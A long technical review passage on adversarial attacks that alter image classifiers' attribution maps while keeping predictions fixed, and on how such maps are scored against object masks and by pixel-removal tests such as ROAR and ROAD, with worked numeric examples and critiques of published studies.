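PGD is only a search procedure, so it can serve either objective. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026), a study of fake-audio detectors, uses PGD, among other methods, to manipulate maps while preserving predictions.

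### Why the two attacks answer different questions

Suppose a PGD attack changes a network's prediction from "goldfish" to "tennis ball". The programmer has to choose which class the map of the perturbed image should explain. Maps for the two classes may differ even on the original photograph, so if the new map explains "tennis ball", part of the change may come from switching classes rather than from instability. A new map for "goldfish" avoids that problem but explains a class the network no longer predicts. In an explanation attack the predicted class stays the same, so the choice doesn't arise.

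A map that hardly changes under PGD is no easier to interpret, because PGD targets the prediction rather than the map. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, report that ordinary prediction attacks, even with much larger perturbations, did not shift maps the way their explanation attack did. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, describe earlier medical work in which attackers changed the predicted class while keeping the map looking much the same.

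Ghorbani and colleagues tested how far a classifier's predictions and its saliency maps are vulnerable to the same perturbations. For 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, they compared the direction that changes the class score fastest with the direction that changes the map fastest. The angle between them was typically close to 90 degrees, as expected for two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), a prediction attack pushes an image across a decision boundary, while an explanation attack moves it along the boundary without crossing it.

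Prediction attacks change attribution maps in measurable ways. Su and Luo divided the positive attribution in their signed BiCAM maps by the negative attribution, using photographs containing at least two classes of object. PGD raised this ratio by 0.57 on average, and two other prediction attacks raised it by 0.46 and 0.79. Using the increase to separate attacked from clean images gave an AUROC of 0.78 for PGD, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, they define the increase relative to the clean version of the same image, which someone who receives only the attacked image doesn't have.

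Kurek and colleagues scored maps under a PGD attack on the prediction, so a method that did well in their tests could still fail under an attack on the map itself.

### How a gradient turns while the output stays put

The model $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ outputs the larger of its two inputs. At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and only $x_1$ affects it, so the gradient is (1, 0). Changing each input by 0.01, to (0.99, 1.00), leaves the output at exactly 1.00 but changes the gradient to (0, 1). All of the attribution has moved from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and this can't be detected from the output.

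Networks built from ReLU units behave in the same way, and $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is itself a tiny ReLU network, $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Each unit either passes its input on or blocks it, and as long as no unit switches, the class score is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, following earlier work, notes that the prediction is therefore piecewise linear and the gradient map piecewise constant. A small step that takes the image from one piece to the next makes the map jump, even though the score changes continuously.

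For a smooth class score $S$, calculus gives an estimate of the change. The score changes by about $\nabla S \cdot \delta$, and the gradient map changes by about

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. An attacker therefore wants a $\delta$ that makes $\nabla S \cdot \delta$ close to zero and $H\delta$ large.

To apply this to the example, replace ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it:

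$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the bend sharper. With $\beta = 10$, the move from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) changes the gradient from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525). Each entry changes by 0.05, which matches the Hessian estimate. With $\beta = 100$, the gradient goes from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73), a change of 0.46 per entry against an estimate of 0.39. With $\beta = 1000$, the gradient flips almost completely, but the estimate is only 0.001 because the starting point lies on a nearly flat piece and the bending happens further along. The Hessian estimate is therefore reliable for smooth networks but not near a sharp kink. In a true ReLU network, the second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the formula gives a change of zero.

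The zero second derivative also makes it hard for attackers to work out which way to change each pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus to compute the perturbation, then tested the perturbed image on the original ReLU network. Later attacks on gradient maps use the same substitution.

Ghorbani and colleagues also used the Hessian to explain why large images are more vulnerable. For a single unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, the perturbation $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ changes every entry of the gradient by the same proportion,

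$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and spreads evenly over $n$ inputs, that sum is $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. This agrees with their finding that maps of CIFAR-10 images were harder to change. However, since every entry changes by the same proportion, the map of a single unit becomes brighter or darker without changing its pattern, and the normalisation that Ghorbani and colleagues apply to every map would remove the effect entirely. A changed pattern needs several units that respond to different pixels.

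### The curvature account

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) make the argument geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. Images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. An attacker who holds the score constant must move along this surface, so the gradient changes direction only as fast as the surface bends. Moving 0.01 along a circle of radius 1 turns the perpendicular by about 0.6 degrees, while the same step along a circle of radius 0.01 turns it by 57 degrees. In the example where the output is the larger of two inputs, the points with an output of 1.00 form a right-angled corner at (1, 1), and the move from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) goes around it.

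For networks with softplus units, Dombrowski and colleagues proved the bound

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\, C\, d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d_g$ is the shortest distance between two images along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. Two images can be close together in pixel values but far apart along the surface, so the map can change a lot between them. As $\beta$ grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the right-hand side grows without limit. This suggests computing maps with a small $\beta$ as a defence.

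The theorem limits how much the map can change but does not guarantee that it will change. A sharply curved surface may still not bend in the direction an attacker can reach. The theorem also covers only the plain gradient. For LRP and similar methods, Dombrowski and colleagues relied on experiments and left the theory to future work.

### The founding experiment

Ghorbani and colleagues posted their paper in 2017 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2019. They attacked 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They ran the same tests on their own CIFAR-10 network, which was 73% accurate. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. Each attack took 300 steps of half a pixel level and changed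 no pixel value by more than 8 levels.

The attacks had three objectives. A top-k attack reduces the share of attribution on the pixels originally most important. A mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of gravity as far as possible, and a targeted attack concentrates attribution in a region the attacker chooses. In one targeted example, the bright area moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the predicted label remained "trailer truck". None of the attacks changed a predicted label, and confidence did not change significantly.

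In the control condition, Ghorbani and colleagues moved every value up or down by 8 levels at random. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. Deliberate attacks reduced the overlap much further. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

The random-noise figure overstates how much the maps change. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the total, and gradient maps are so speckled that the pixels in that group change easily. Ghorbani and colleagues reported in an appendix that random noise did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. They also found that the shift in the centre of gravity matched people's impression of change better than the overlap did. The shift in the centre and the cloud example are therefore stronger evidence of fragility.

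### Copying another image's map

Ghorbani and colleagues mostly pushed the map away from where it started. Dombrowski and colleagues made it match a target $h^t$ by minimising

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $g$ is the network's whole output vector and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to preserve it. Their targets were usually maps of other photographs, so that an image of a dog received the map of a cat. In one demonstration the target was a line of text announcing that the explanation had been manipulated.

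Dombrowski and colleagues ran the attack on 100 random ImageNet images for each of six methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP, using the convolutional network VGG-16. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, no classification changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. Results were comparable on three other convolutional networks. The attack has no fixed radius. Instead, they kept pixel values in the valid range and checked afterwards that the perturbed images looked like the originals. The number of steps is also unclear, since it is a few thousand in the main text but 500 to 1,500 for VGG-16 in the supplement.

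The design is still in use. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* applied it to 100 pairs of ImageNet images on VGG-16 and found that its new method kept more of the original map than five older methods did. It notes that such an attack works only on maps that a program can differentiate. A method that interferes with differentiation may therefore seem robust only because the attack is weak.

### An attack without access to the network

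Both of these attacks need the network's gradients, but the attack in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the network's predictions and maps, and it has no search loop.

1. Classify the original image and note the runner-up class, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. From the available images of that class, pick one that the network classifies with very high confidence.
3. Compute its map and select a fraction $k$ of its colour values, those with the highest positive attribution.
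4. At those positions only, mix a share $\alpha$ of the cat image into the dog image.

They attacked ImageNet photographs on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They measured the change in a map as the sum of absolute differences divided by the sum of the original map's absolute values, and compared the attack with Gaussian noise. The results for $\alpha = 0.06$ and $k = 10\%$ are below, where DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference images.

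| Network and method | Change under attack | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain gradient | 61.3% | 52.2% |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% |
| ViT-B/16, plain gradient | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% | 56.3% |

The attack clearly affected the transformer's maps in a way that noise did not, but on ResNet-18 noise alone would have caused most of the change. With the smallest injections ($\alpha = 0.03$, $k = 1\%$), noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack did (15.1% against 11.5%), so Pesce and colleagues' claim that their attack significantly outperforms noise at equal $\alpha$ is too broad. The attacked images also differed slightly more from the originals than the noisy ones did.

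The percentages can mislead because halving every value in a map would count as a 50% change, even though the pattern stayed the same. The method also has no step to keep the predicted class the same. For the plain gradient rows in the table, confidence in the original class changed by 2.5 percentage points on ResNet-18 and 1.8 on ViT-B/16, but with the strongest injections reported for DeepLIFT SHAP, it changed by about 17 and 13 points.

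### Adversarial and natural noise in medical images

Repetto and colleagues compared deliberate attacks with damage that occurs to medical images in ordinary use. They trained four convolutional networks and four transformers on skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They applied eight attribution methods to the convolutional networks and two to the transformers. The two transformer methods were AttnLRP and a combination of Grad-CAM++ with LibraGrad, which modifies the backward pass.

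Their explanation attack reduces the attribution on the pixels that were originally most important. It runs for 100 steps and keeps the perturbation within a radius of 2/255. The loss penalizes moving away from the original prediction, and the program keeps a perturbed image only if its label is unchanged. They attacked 100 random images per method. To test natural noise, they reduced the contrast, applied JPEG compression or added speckle, and used every test image. The table gives the structural similarity between the skin images' maps before and after perturbation, where 1 means identical.

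| Network and method | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ViT, AttnLRP | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| ViT, LibraGrad | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Grad-CAM maps change little under lower contrast and a lot under attack, as one might expect. AttnLRP on the ViT shows the opposite pattern, and JPEG compression altered its maps more than the attack did. But the columns are not directly comparable, because the natural corruptions had no 2/255 limit and changed some predictions. For example, JPEG compression reduced the ViT's accuracy on skin images from 0.93 to 0.80. The attack column covers only maps whose predicted class stayed the same, while the JPEG and speckle columns combine map instability with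 the effect of changed predictions. Lower contrast gives a cleaner comparison because it hardly changed accuracy.

The SmoothGrad row is odd because four very different disturbances gave almost the same similarity. The other two measures that Repetto and colleagues used were also nearly constant on this network. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so two runs on the same untouched image can differ unless the program reuses the seed. Perhaps much of the 0.38 shortfall comes from that noise and very little from the disturbances. Computing SmoothGrad twice on clean images would show whether it does.

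AttnLRP's high scores under attack are also provisional. Its similarity on the ViT was 0.92 or more on all three datasets, but on MedViT, a transformer designed for medical images, it fell to 0.53 for chest X-rays. Where an attack of 100 steps found no damaging perturbation, a longer one still might, and Ghorbani and colleagues used three times as many steps. The results also contain a small inconsistency. Repetto and colleagues print the transformer scores in two tables, and a measure of spatial agreement for LibraGrad on one network is 0.75 in one and 0.50 in the other.

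### Attacks on other transformers

Babadi and Karimipour attacked CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in one shared space. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its class token with the text vector for each label, but the maps in their study come from comparing each patch with a text vector. Their attack, X-Shift, pulls selected patches towards an unrelated word, such as "ground" in a photograph of a bench, while penalising any change in the class token's prediction.

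On ImageNet images with a ViT-B/16, the most relevant patches before and after the attack had an intersection-over-union of 0.487. If both groups are the same size, they share about 65% of their patches. No class probability changed by more than 0.004. The effect was much weaker on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, where overlaps were between 0.73 and 0.87. X-Shift perturbations made for ViT-B/32 also reduced the overlap on ViT-L/14, to 0.63.

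CLIP's prediction comes from the class token and the map from the patches, which helps explain the result, since an attacker can change the patches with limited effect on the prediction. X-Shift is therefore good evidence that patch-text maps are a weak guide to the prediction, but it doesn't show that gradient or relevance maps of the same model would move as far.

An attack on an audio model can leave a trace that people hear rather than see. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* attacked several detectors, including a transformer that processes sound as a spectrogram. For that model, PGD reduced median speech quality to 2.77 out of a maximum of 4.5. An attack that hid its noise beneath louder sounds, where people can't hear it, kept quality at 4.06.

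Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 8 levels, so attackers replace words. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes ExplainFooler, a 2021 attack that looks for sentences with a similar meaning and the same predicted label but different attributions. It changed fewer than 10% of the words on average. The rank correlation between the old and new word scores fell by over 20%, both for Integrated Gradients and for LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered versions of the input.

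### Should the map have changed?

Ju and colleagues object to the usual conclusion from such attacks. A perturbation may have changed how the network reaches its answer, in which case a faithful method ought to produce a different map. An unchanged label hardly rules this out, because a two-class network that reached its answers completely at random would keep its label half the time. Ghorbani and colleagues had similarly conceded that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and perturbed images, and that the fragility belongs to the network.

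The example of the larger input helps test this. The table gives the attribution to $x_1$ and $x_2$ before and after the move. Methods that need a baseline use zero. An input's Shapley value is the effect of switching it on, averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched on.

| Method | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
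| Gradient with softplus, $\beta = 10$ | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) |
| Shapley value | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. At (1.00, 0.99), a very small change to $x_1$ alters the output and a very small change to $x_2$ does not, so the gradient correctly flips when the inputs swap places. But the gradient map does not show that the model relied on $x_1$ and could have done without $x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output only from 1.00 to 0.99, because $x_2$ then determines the output. For changes of that size, the two inputs are nearly interchangeable both before and after the attack, so the Shapley values barely change.

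Ju and colleagues are right that a changed map does not prove a faulty method, but their objection does less to support the usual reading of a gradient map as a picture of what the network used. When Dombrowski and colleagues made a map spell out a sentence, the gradient at that image did have that shape. The network is unlikely to have started recognising the object by means of a sentence. It is more likely that the gradient at a single point is a poor summary of how the network classifies.

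There is evidence that a transformer's internal representation of an image can change greatly while the image looks the same. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) used a gradient search to give one medical image the internal representation of another, with changes too small to notice. That search targeted the representation directly, so it does not establish that explanation attacks have the same effect. Babadi and Karimipour compared the class token's vector before and after X-Shift. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the cosine similarity was 0.805, or an angle of about 36 degrees, even though the class probabilities were almost constant.

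### What an unchanged class settles

Holding the predicted class constant rules out one legitimate reason for the map to change, which is that it explains a different class. It also makes the attack relevant in practice, because a hospital that monitors only its model's diagnoses would not notice if the highlighted region moved from the diseased part of a lung to somewhere irrelevant.

A perturbation that preserves the predicted class can still change the model's confidence. With two classes, the probability of "pneumonia" can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the label, and a faithful map might well look different at 0.51. Dombrowski and colleagues limited such changes by holding the whole output vector nearly constant, but this still constrains the computation only loosely. An ImageNet classifier returns 1,000 probabilities that add up to one, so fixing all of them imposes 999 conditions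 on 150,528 colour values. An attacker can still change the image in roughly 149,500 independent directions.

Requiring an identical computation would be too strict. In a ReLU network, the gradient of the class score depends only on which units are active, so an attack can't change a plain gradient map without switching at least one unit on or off. By that standard, the model's reasoning changes in every successful attack, and Ju and colleagues could never be wrong. A more useful check is to cover the highlighted region and measure how the score changes. If covering the cloud in the attacked photograph hardly lowers the score for "trailer truck", and covering the truck lowers it sharply, the new map is misleading regardless of what happened inside the network.

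## Scoring a map against an object mask or by removing pixels

Most published comparisons score a map either by checking it against an outline of the object in the image or by removing the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction worsens. Both scores were in use before anyone applied them to attacked images, and a prediction attack changes what they measure.

### The ImageNet-segmentation protocol

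Chefer and colleagues tested Transformer Attribution (TA) on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet images from 445 classes with masks that separate object from background. They treated each map as a soft segmentation, in which a higher attribution is stronger evidence that the pixel belongs to the object. To get a hard segmentation, they labelled pixels above the map's mean value "object" and the rest "background".

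Comparing the result with the mask gives four counts. True positives (TP) are object pixels that the map labels correctly, and true negatives (TN) are correctly labelled background pixels. False positives (FP) are background pixels labelled "object", and false negatives (FN) are object pixels labelled "background". For an image of $n$ pixels,

$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{n}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

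The two fractions in mIoU, the mean intersection over union, are the overlaps for the object and for the background.

Kurek and colleagues give pixel accuracy as $TP/n$, which leaves out the true negatives. The usual measure counts every correctly labelled pixel, as the code in DagsHub's *segmentation metrics* does. Under their formula, a perfect map of an object that fills 30% of the image would score 0.3. The formula is probably a mistake in the write-up, because they built on Chefer's code and their score for TA without an attack, 79.72%, nearly matches the 79.70% in the 2021 paper.

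The third score, average precision, needs no threshold. It lowers the threshold step by step from the map's highest value to its lowest. At step $k$, precision $P_k$ is the share of selected pixels that belong to the object, and recall $R_k$ is the share of the object that the selection covers. The formula in scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* is

$$AP = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Kurek and colleagues define mAP only as the mean average precision of the segmentation and don't say what the mean is taken over. In object detection, it is usually taken over classes. For segmentation scores like these, TorchUncertainty's *SegmentationBinaryAveragePrecision* computes the average precision for each image and then averages over images.

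### Eight pixels

In an example image of eight pixels, pixels 1 to 3 are the object and the map is (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0). Pixels 1, 2 and 4 are above the map's mean of 0.325, so they count as object. This gives two true positives, one false positive, one false negative and four true negatives, so pixel accuracy is 6/8, or 0.75. Intersection over union is 2/4 for the object and 4/6 for the background, so mIoU is 0.58. When the pixels are ranked by map value, the object pixels come first, second and fourth, with precisions of 1, 1 and 3/4, so average precision is 0.92.

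Lowering the first value from 0.9 to 0.55 weakens the map on the object, but it also lowers the mean to 0.281, so pixel 3, at 0.3, is now above the mean. Pixel accuracy rises to 0.875 and mIoU to 0.775. Average precision stays at 0.92 because the object pixels still rank first, second and fourth.

Mean thresholding therefore depends on the relative sizes of the values, while average precision depends only on their order. Multiplying the whole map by ten changes neither score. Squaring every value keeps the order but makes the large values larger relative to the small ones. In the second map, this puts pixel 3 back below the mean, so pixel accuracy returns to 0.75. Squaring a map to make the heatmap crisper could therefore change its score.

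Other studies use the same dataset with a different threshold. *LeGrad* (2024) sets it at 0.5. Su and Luo, who used other ImageNet annotations, rescale each map to the range 0 to 1 and then threshold it at 0.5. Under their rule, pixel 3 of the second map has a value of exactly 0.5, so its label depends on whether the code includes values equal to the threshold.

The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of two methods on real images. Chefer and colleagues report that partial LRP scores higher than Rollout on pixel accuracy (76.3% against 73.5%) but slightly lower on mAP (84.7% against 84.8%).

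Pixel accuracy has another weakness when objects are small. In the eight-pixel example, a map that selects nothing scores 0.625 because five of the pixels are background. On the VOC 2012 photographs, Su and Luo report a pixel accuracy of 0.81 for Rollout and an IoU of 0.07. That IoU must cover the object alone, because an accuracy of 0.81 implies a high background IoU, and including it would have raised the mean far above 0.07. The figure is therefore not comparable with an mIoU from the 2021 protocol.

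### The pointing game

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced a simpler test, the pointing game. The programmer computes a map for an object class present in the image. The map scores a hit if its highest pixel lies on an object of that class, and a miss otherwise. *There and Back Again* (2020) allows a tolerance of 15 pixels and averages the per-class hit rates so that common classes do not dominate. It also reports results on a difficult subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. On easier images, even a random pixel often scores a hit.

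The pointing game needs no threshold, but it ignores everything except the maximum, as *CAMERAS* (2021) objects. A map with one bright pixel on the dog and noise everywhere else wins. *Score-CAM* (2019) therefore proposed an energy-based version, which *SS-CAM* (2020) writes as

$$\text{Proportion} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{box}} L^c_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{box}} L^c_{ij} + \sum_{(i,j)\notin \text{box}} L^c_{ij}}$$

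The energy-based pointing game measures the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the object's bounding box. The box also contains background, and *Score-CAM* acknowledges that a segmentation mask would be more accurate.

Adding 0.1 to every value of the first eight-pixel map does not change pixel accuracy, mIoU or average precision, but it lowers the energy score from 0.69 to 0.62. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, which cancels such a shift.

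The table gives these scores for both eight-pixel maps. It also gives the mean absolute error between map and mask, which *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) uses.

| Score | First value 0.9 | First value 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| mIoU | 0.58 | 0.775 |
| Average precision | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Energy inside the object | 0.69 | 0.64 |
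| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.29 |

So the same change to one pixel improves two scores, worsens two and leaves two unchanged.

### What an object mask leaves out

An object mask shows where the object is but not what the classifier used, as Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human-made labels implies. *RISE* (2018) raises the same objection to every score that relies on human judgement.

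*What You See is What You Classify* acknowledges that attributions are not segmentations but argues that several mask-based scores together still allow a standardised assessment. This argument supports using the scores as a common standard but does not address doubts about what they measure. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* goes further and considers it reasonable to expect a reliable map to overlap with the target object.

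That expectation seems fair for maps with very low scores. Classifiers presumably use the object in most photographs, so a map that misses it nearly everywhere is suspect. Labelling each pixel by a coin toss gives a pixel accuracy of about 50%, whatever the size of the object. Chefer and colleagues report 51.1% for full LRP, which is hard to explain by the classifier's use of backgrounds.

The objection is much stronger at the top of the scale. A segmentation program could score close to 100% without using the classifier. If a network recognises a dog by its head, a faithful map that highlights only the head scores lower than an unfaithful map that covers the whole dog. The pointing game avoids this second problem because it doesn't require the map to cover the full object. When an image contains two classes, it also penalises a map that is the same for both. Scoring against the ImageNet-segmentation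 masks can't do this because they distinguish only foreground from background.

### Positive and negative perturbation tests

Removal tests compare the map with the network's behaviour, so they need no object mask. Positive and negative perturbation tests are removal tests, unrelated to adversarial perturbation despite their name. Chefer and colleagues ran them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

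1. Compute a map for the intact image and rank the pixels by relevance.
2. For the positive test, mask out the most relevant 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. For the negative test, start with the least relevant.
3. At each level, classify the masked images and record the share that the network still gets right.
4. Plot this accuracy against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve (AUC).

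With a good map, accuracy should fall early in the positive test, giving a small area, and stay high for longer in the negative test, giving a large one. A random ranking would give about equal areas. Full LRP's areas were nearly equal, at 41.9% in the positive test and 43.5% in the negative test, which is consistent with its near-chance pixel accuracy. TA's were 17.0% and 54.2%.

The area also depends on whether the code divides by the curve's width, which is 0.8 because the curve runs from 0.1 to 0.9. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to zero over that range, the area is 0.32 without the division and 0.40 with it.

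Su and Luo remove a ViT's 196 patches one at a time, in most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first order, and subtract the area under the curve for the first order from that for the second. This cancels some of the damage that masking does regardless of the map, but not all of it, because the two orders leave holes of different shapes.

*RISE* proposed two closely related tests, deletion and insertion. They measure the probability of one class in one image, whereas the perturbation tests measure accuracy over many images. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important, while insertion usually starts from a blurred copy and restores the real pixels in the same order. A better map gives a smaller area under the probability curve for deletion and a larger one for insertion.

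According to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross can be read to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network no longer recognizes the albatross at all. This reading is correct if the network's probability for "albatross" drops abruptly from 1 to 0 at that point. The area is also 0.27 if the probability declines steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 54% of pixels removed, or if it starts at 0.27 and never changes. In the last case, the map has not identified any pixels that affect the prediction, and the area is low only because the network assigned "albatross" a low probability from the start.

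### Unfamiliar images and ROAR

Networks learn from intact photographs, so a photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels may have been important, or the image may have become too strange. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels evidently contained most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

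Their remedy is ROAR (Remove and Retrain). It computes maps for both the training and test images, replaces the top-ranked pixels in both sets with the mean colour, and trains a network from scratch on the result. A lower accuracy means a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks each time. For 18 attribution methods, that comes to 450 networks per dataset. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 networks for eight methods and ran the test on small CIFAR-10 images because ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

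Under ROAR, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did much better.

The main objection to ROAR is that it scores a retrained network rather than the one the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that the result reflects which features matter in the dataset more than which matter to the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of network but answer that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. Redundant features are another problem, since accuracy may hold until the last copy of the same information is removed. Hooker and colleagues test several levels of removal partly for this reason.

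An experiment run in support of ROAR can also be used to argue against it. The data had 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and the 12 uninformative features were ranked as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

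But in the formula that generates the data, all 16 features share a noise term about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model can use the 12 "useless" features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. If the original model did this, it relied on those 12 features, and the drop in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected that. ROAR showed that a retrained model could be accurate without them. Which test is right depends on whether the map is meant to explain the trained network or the data.

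### The fill value and ROAD

Removing a pixel means replacing its value, and the choice of replacement can decide which map does better. Suppose a class score is $x_2 - x_1$ and the image is (0.1, 0.6), so the score is 0.5. With a black fill of 0, removing pixel 1 raises the score to 0.6 and removing pixel 2 lowers it to −0.1, so a map that ranks pixel 2 first does better. With a white fill of 1, removing pixel 1 lowers the score to −0.4 and removing pixel 2 raises it to 0.9, so the opposite ranking does better. If the fill is the average of the two pixels, as in a heavily blurred copy, both removals give 0.25 and the maps tie.

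A phrase such as "masked to zero" is also ambiguous, because zero is black on the original scale but the average colour after standard ImageNet preprocessing, which subtracts the mean. *Learn to Rank* (2026) addresses this by reporting scores for black, mean-coloured and blurred fills. Vision transformers can also run without the tokens of the removed patches, which is the idea behind *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023). This avoids choosing a fill colour, though a sequence with missing patches may also differ from the training data.

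In ROAR, a constant fill can also give a map a bad score for being precise. If a map highlights a bird precisely, removing those pixels leaves a grey hole in the shape of a bird, and the retrained network can learn to recognise the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tested this by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. The masks contained almost as much information about the class as the filled images did.

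The same paper proposed ROAD, or Remove and Debias, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds noise. This makes the removed region much harder to see, so its shape reveals less. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD is restricted to images because it relies on neighbouring pixels resembling each other.

ROAD still tends to give blurry maps better scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) began by comparing two random ways of removing pixels, neither of which used the network, on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs.

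| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.756 | 0.659 |
| 50% | 0.710 | 0.282 |
| 90% | 0.620 | 0.053 |

A rectangle hides whole parts of the bird, while scattered gaps leave enough pixels everywhere to guess the rest. Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps with a Gaussian filter. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the mean score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Even without added blur, the smoothness of a method's masks accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

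They also give a proof using an image with two random pixels, where the label equals pixel 1. One map marks whichever pixel the model relies on, which is pixel 2 half the time. Another map always marks pixel 1. Removing the pixel marked by the second map always destroys the label, while removing the pixel marked by the first does so only half the time. The second map therefore gets the better score, even though it contains no information about the model.

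Song and colleagues would keep ROAR and ROAD but recommend publishing a measure of blurriness next to the score. This would be particularly useful for vision transformers, where an attention map enlarged from a 14-by-14 grid is smooth, while a gradient map is speckled. Part of the attention map's advantage over the gradient map in a removal test may come from its resolution.

### Scores after a prediction attack

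Even without an attack, studies differ on which class the scored map should explain. Nishankar and colleagues use the predicted class, while *LeGrad* uses the true class. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) follows Chefer and colleagues in computing maps for both classes. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the map for one photograph explains the correct label, "kuvasz", although the network predicted "English setter". The choice makes little difference to a mask-based score here, because both labels refer to the same dog.

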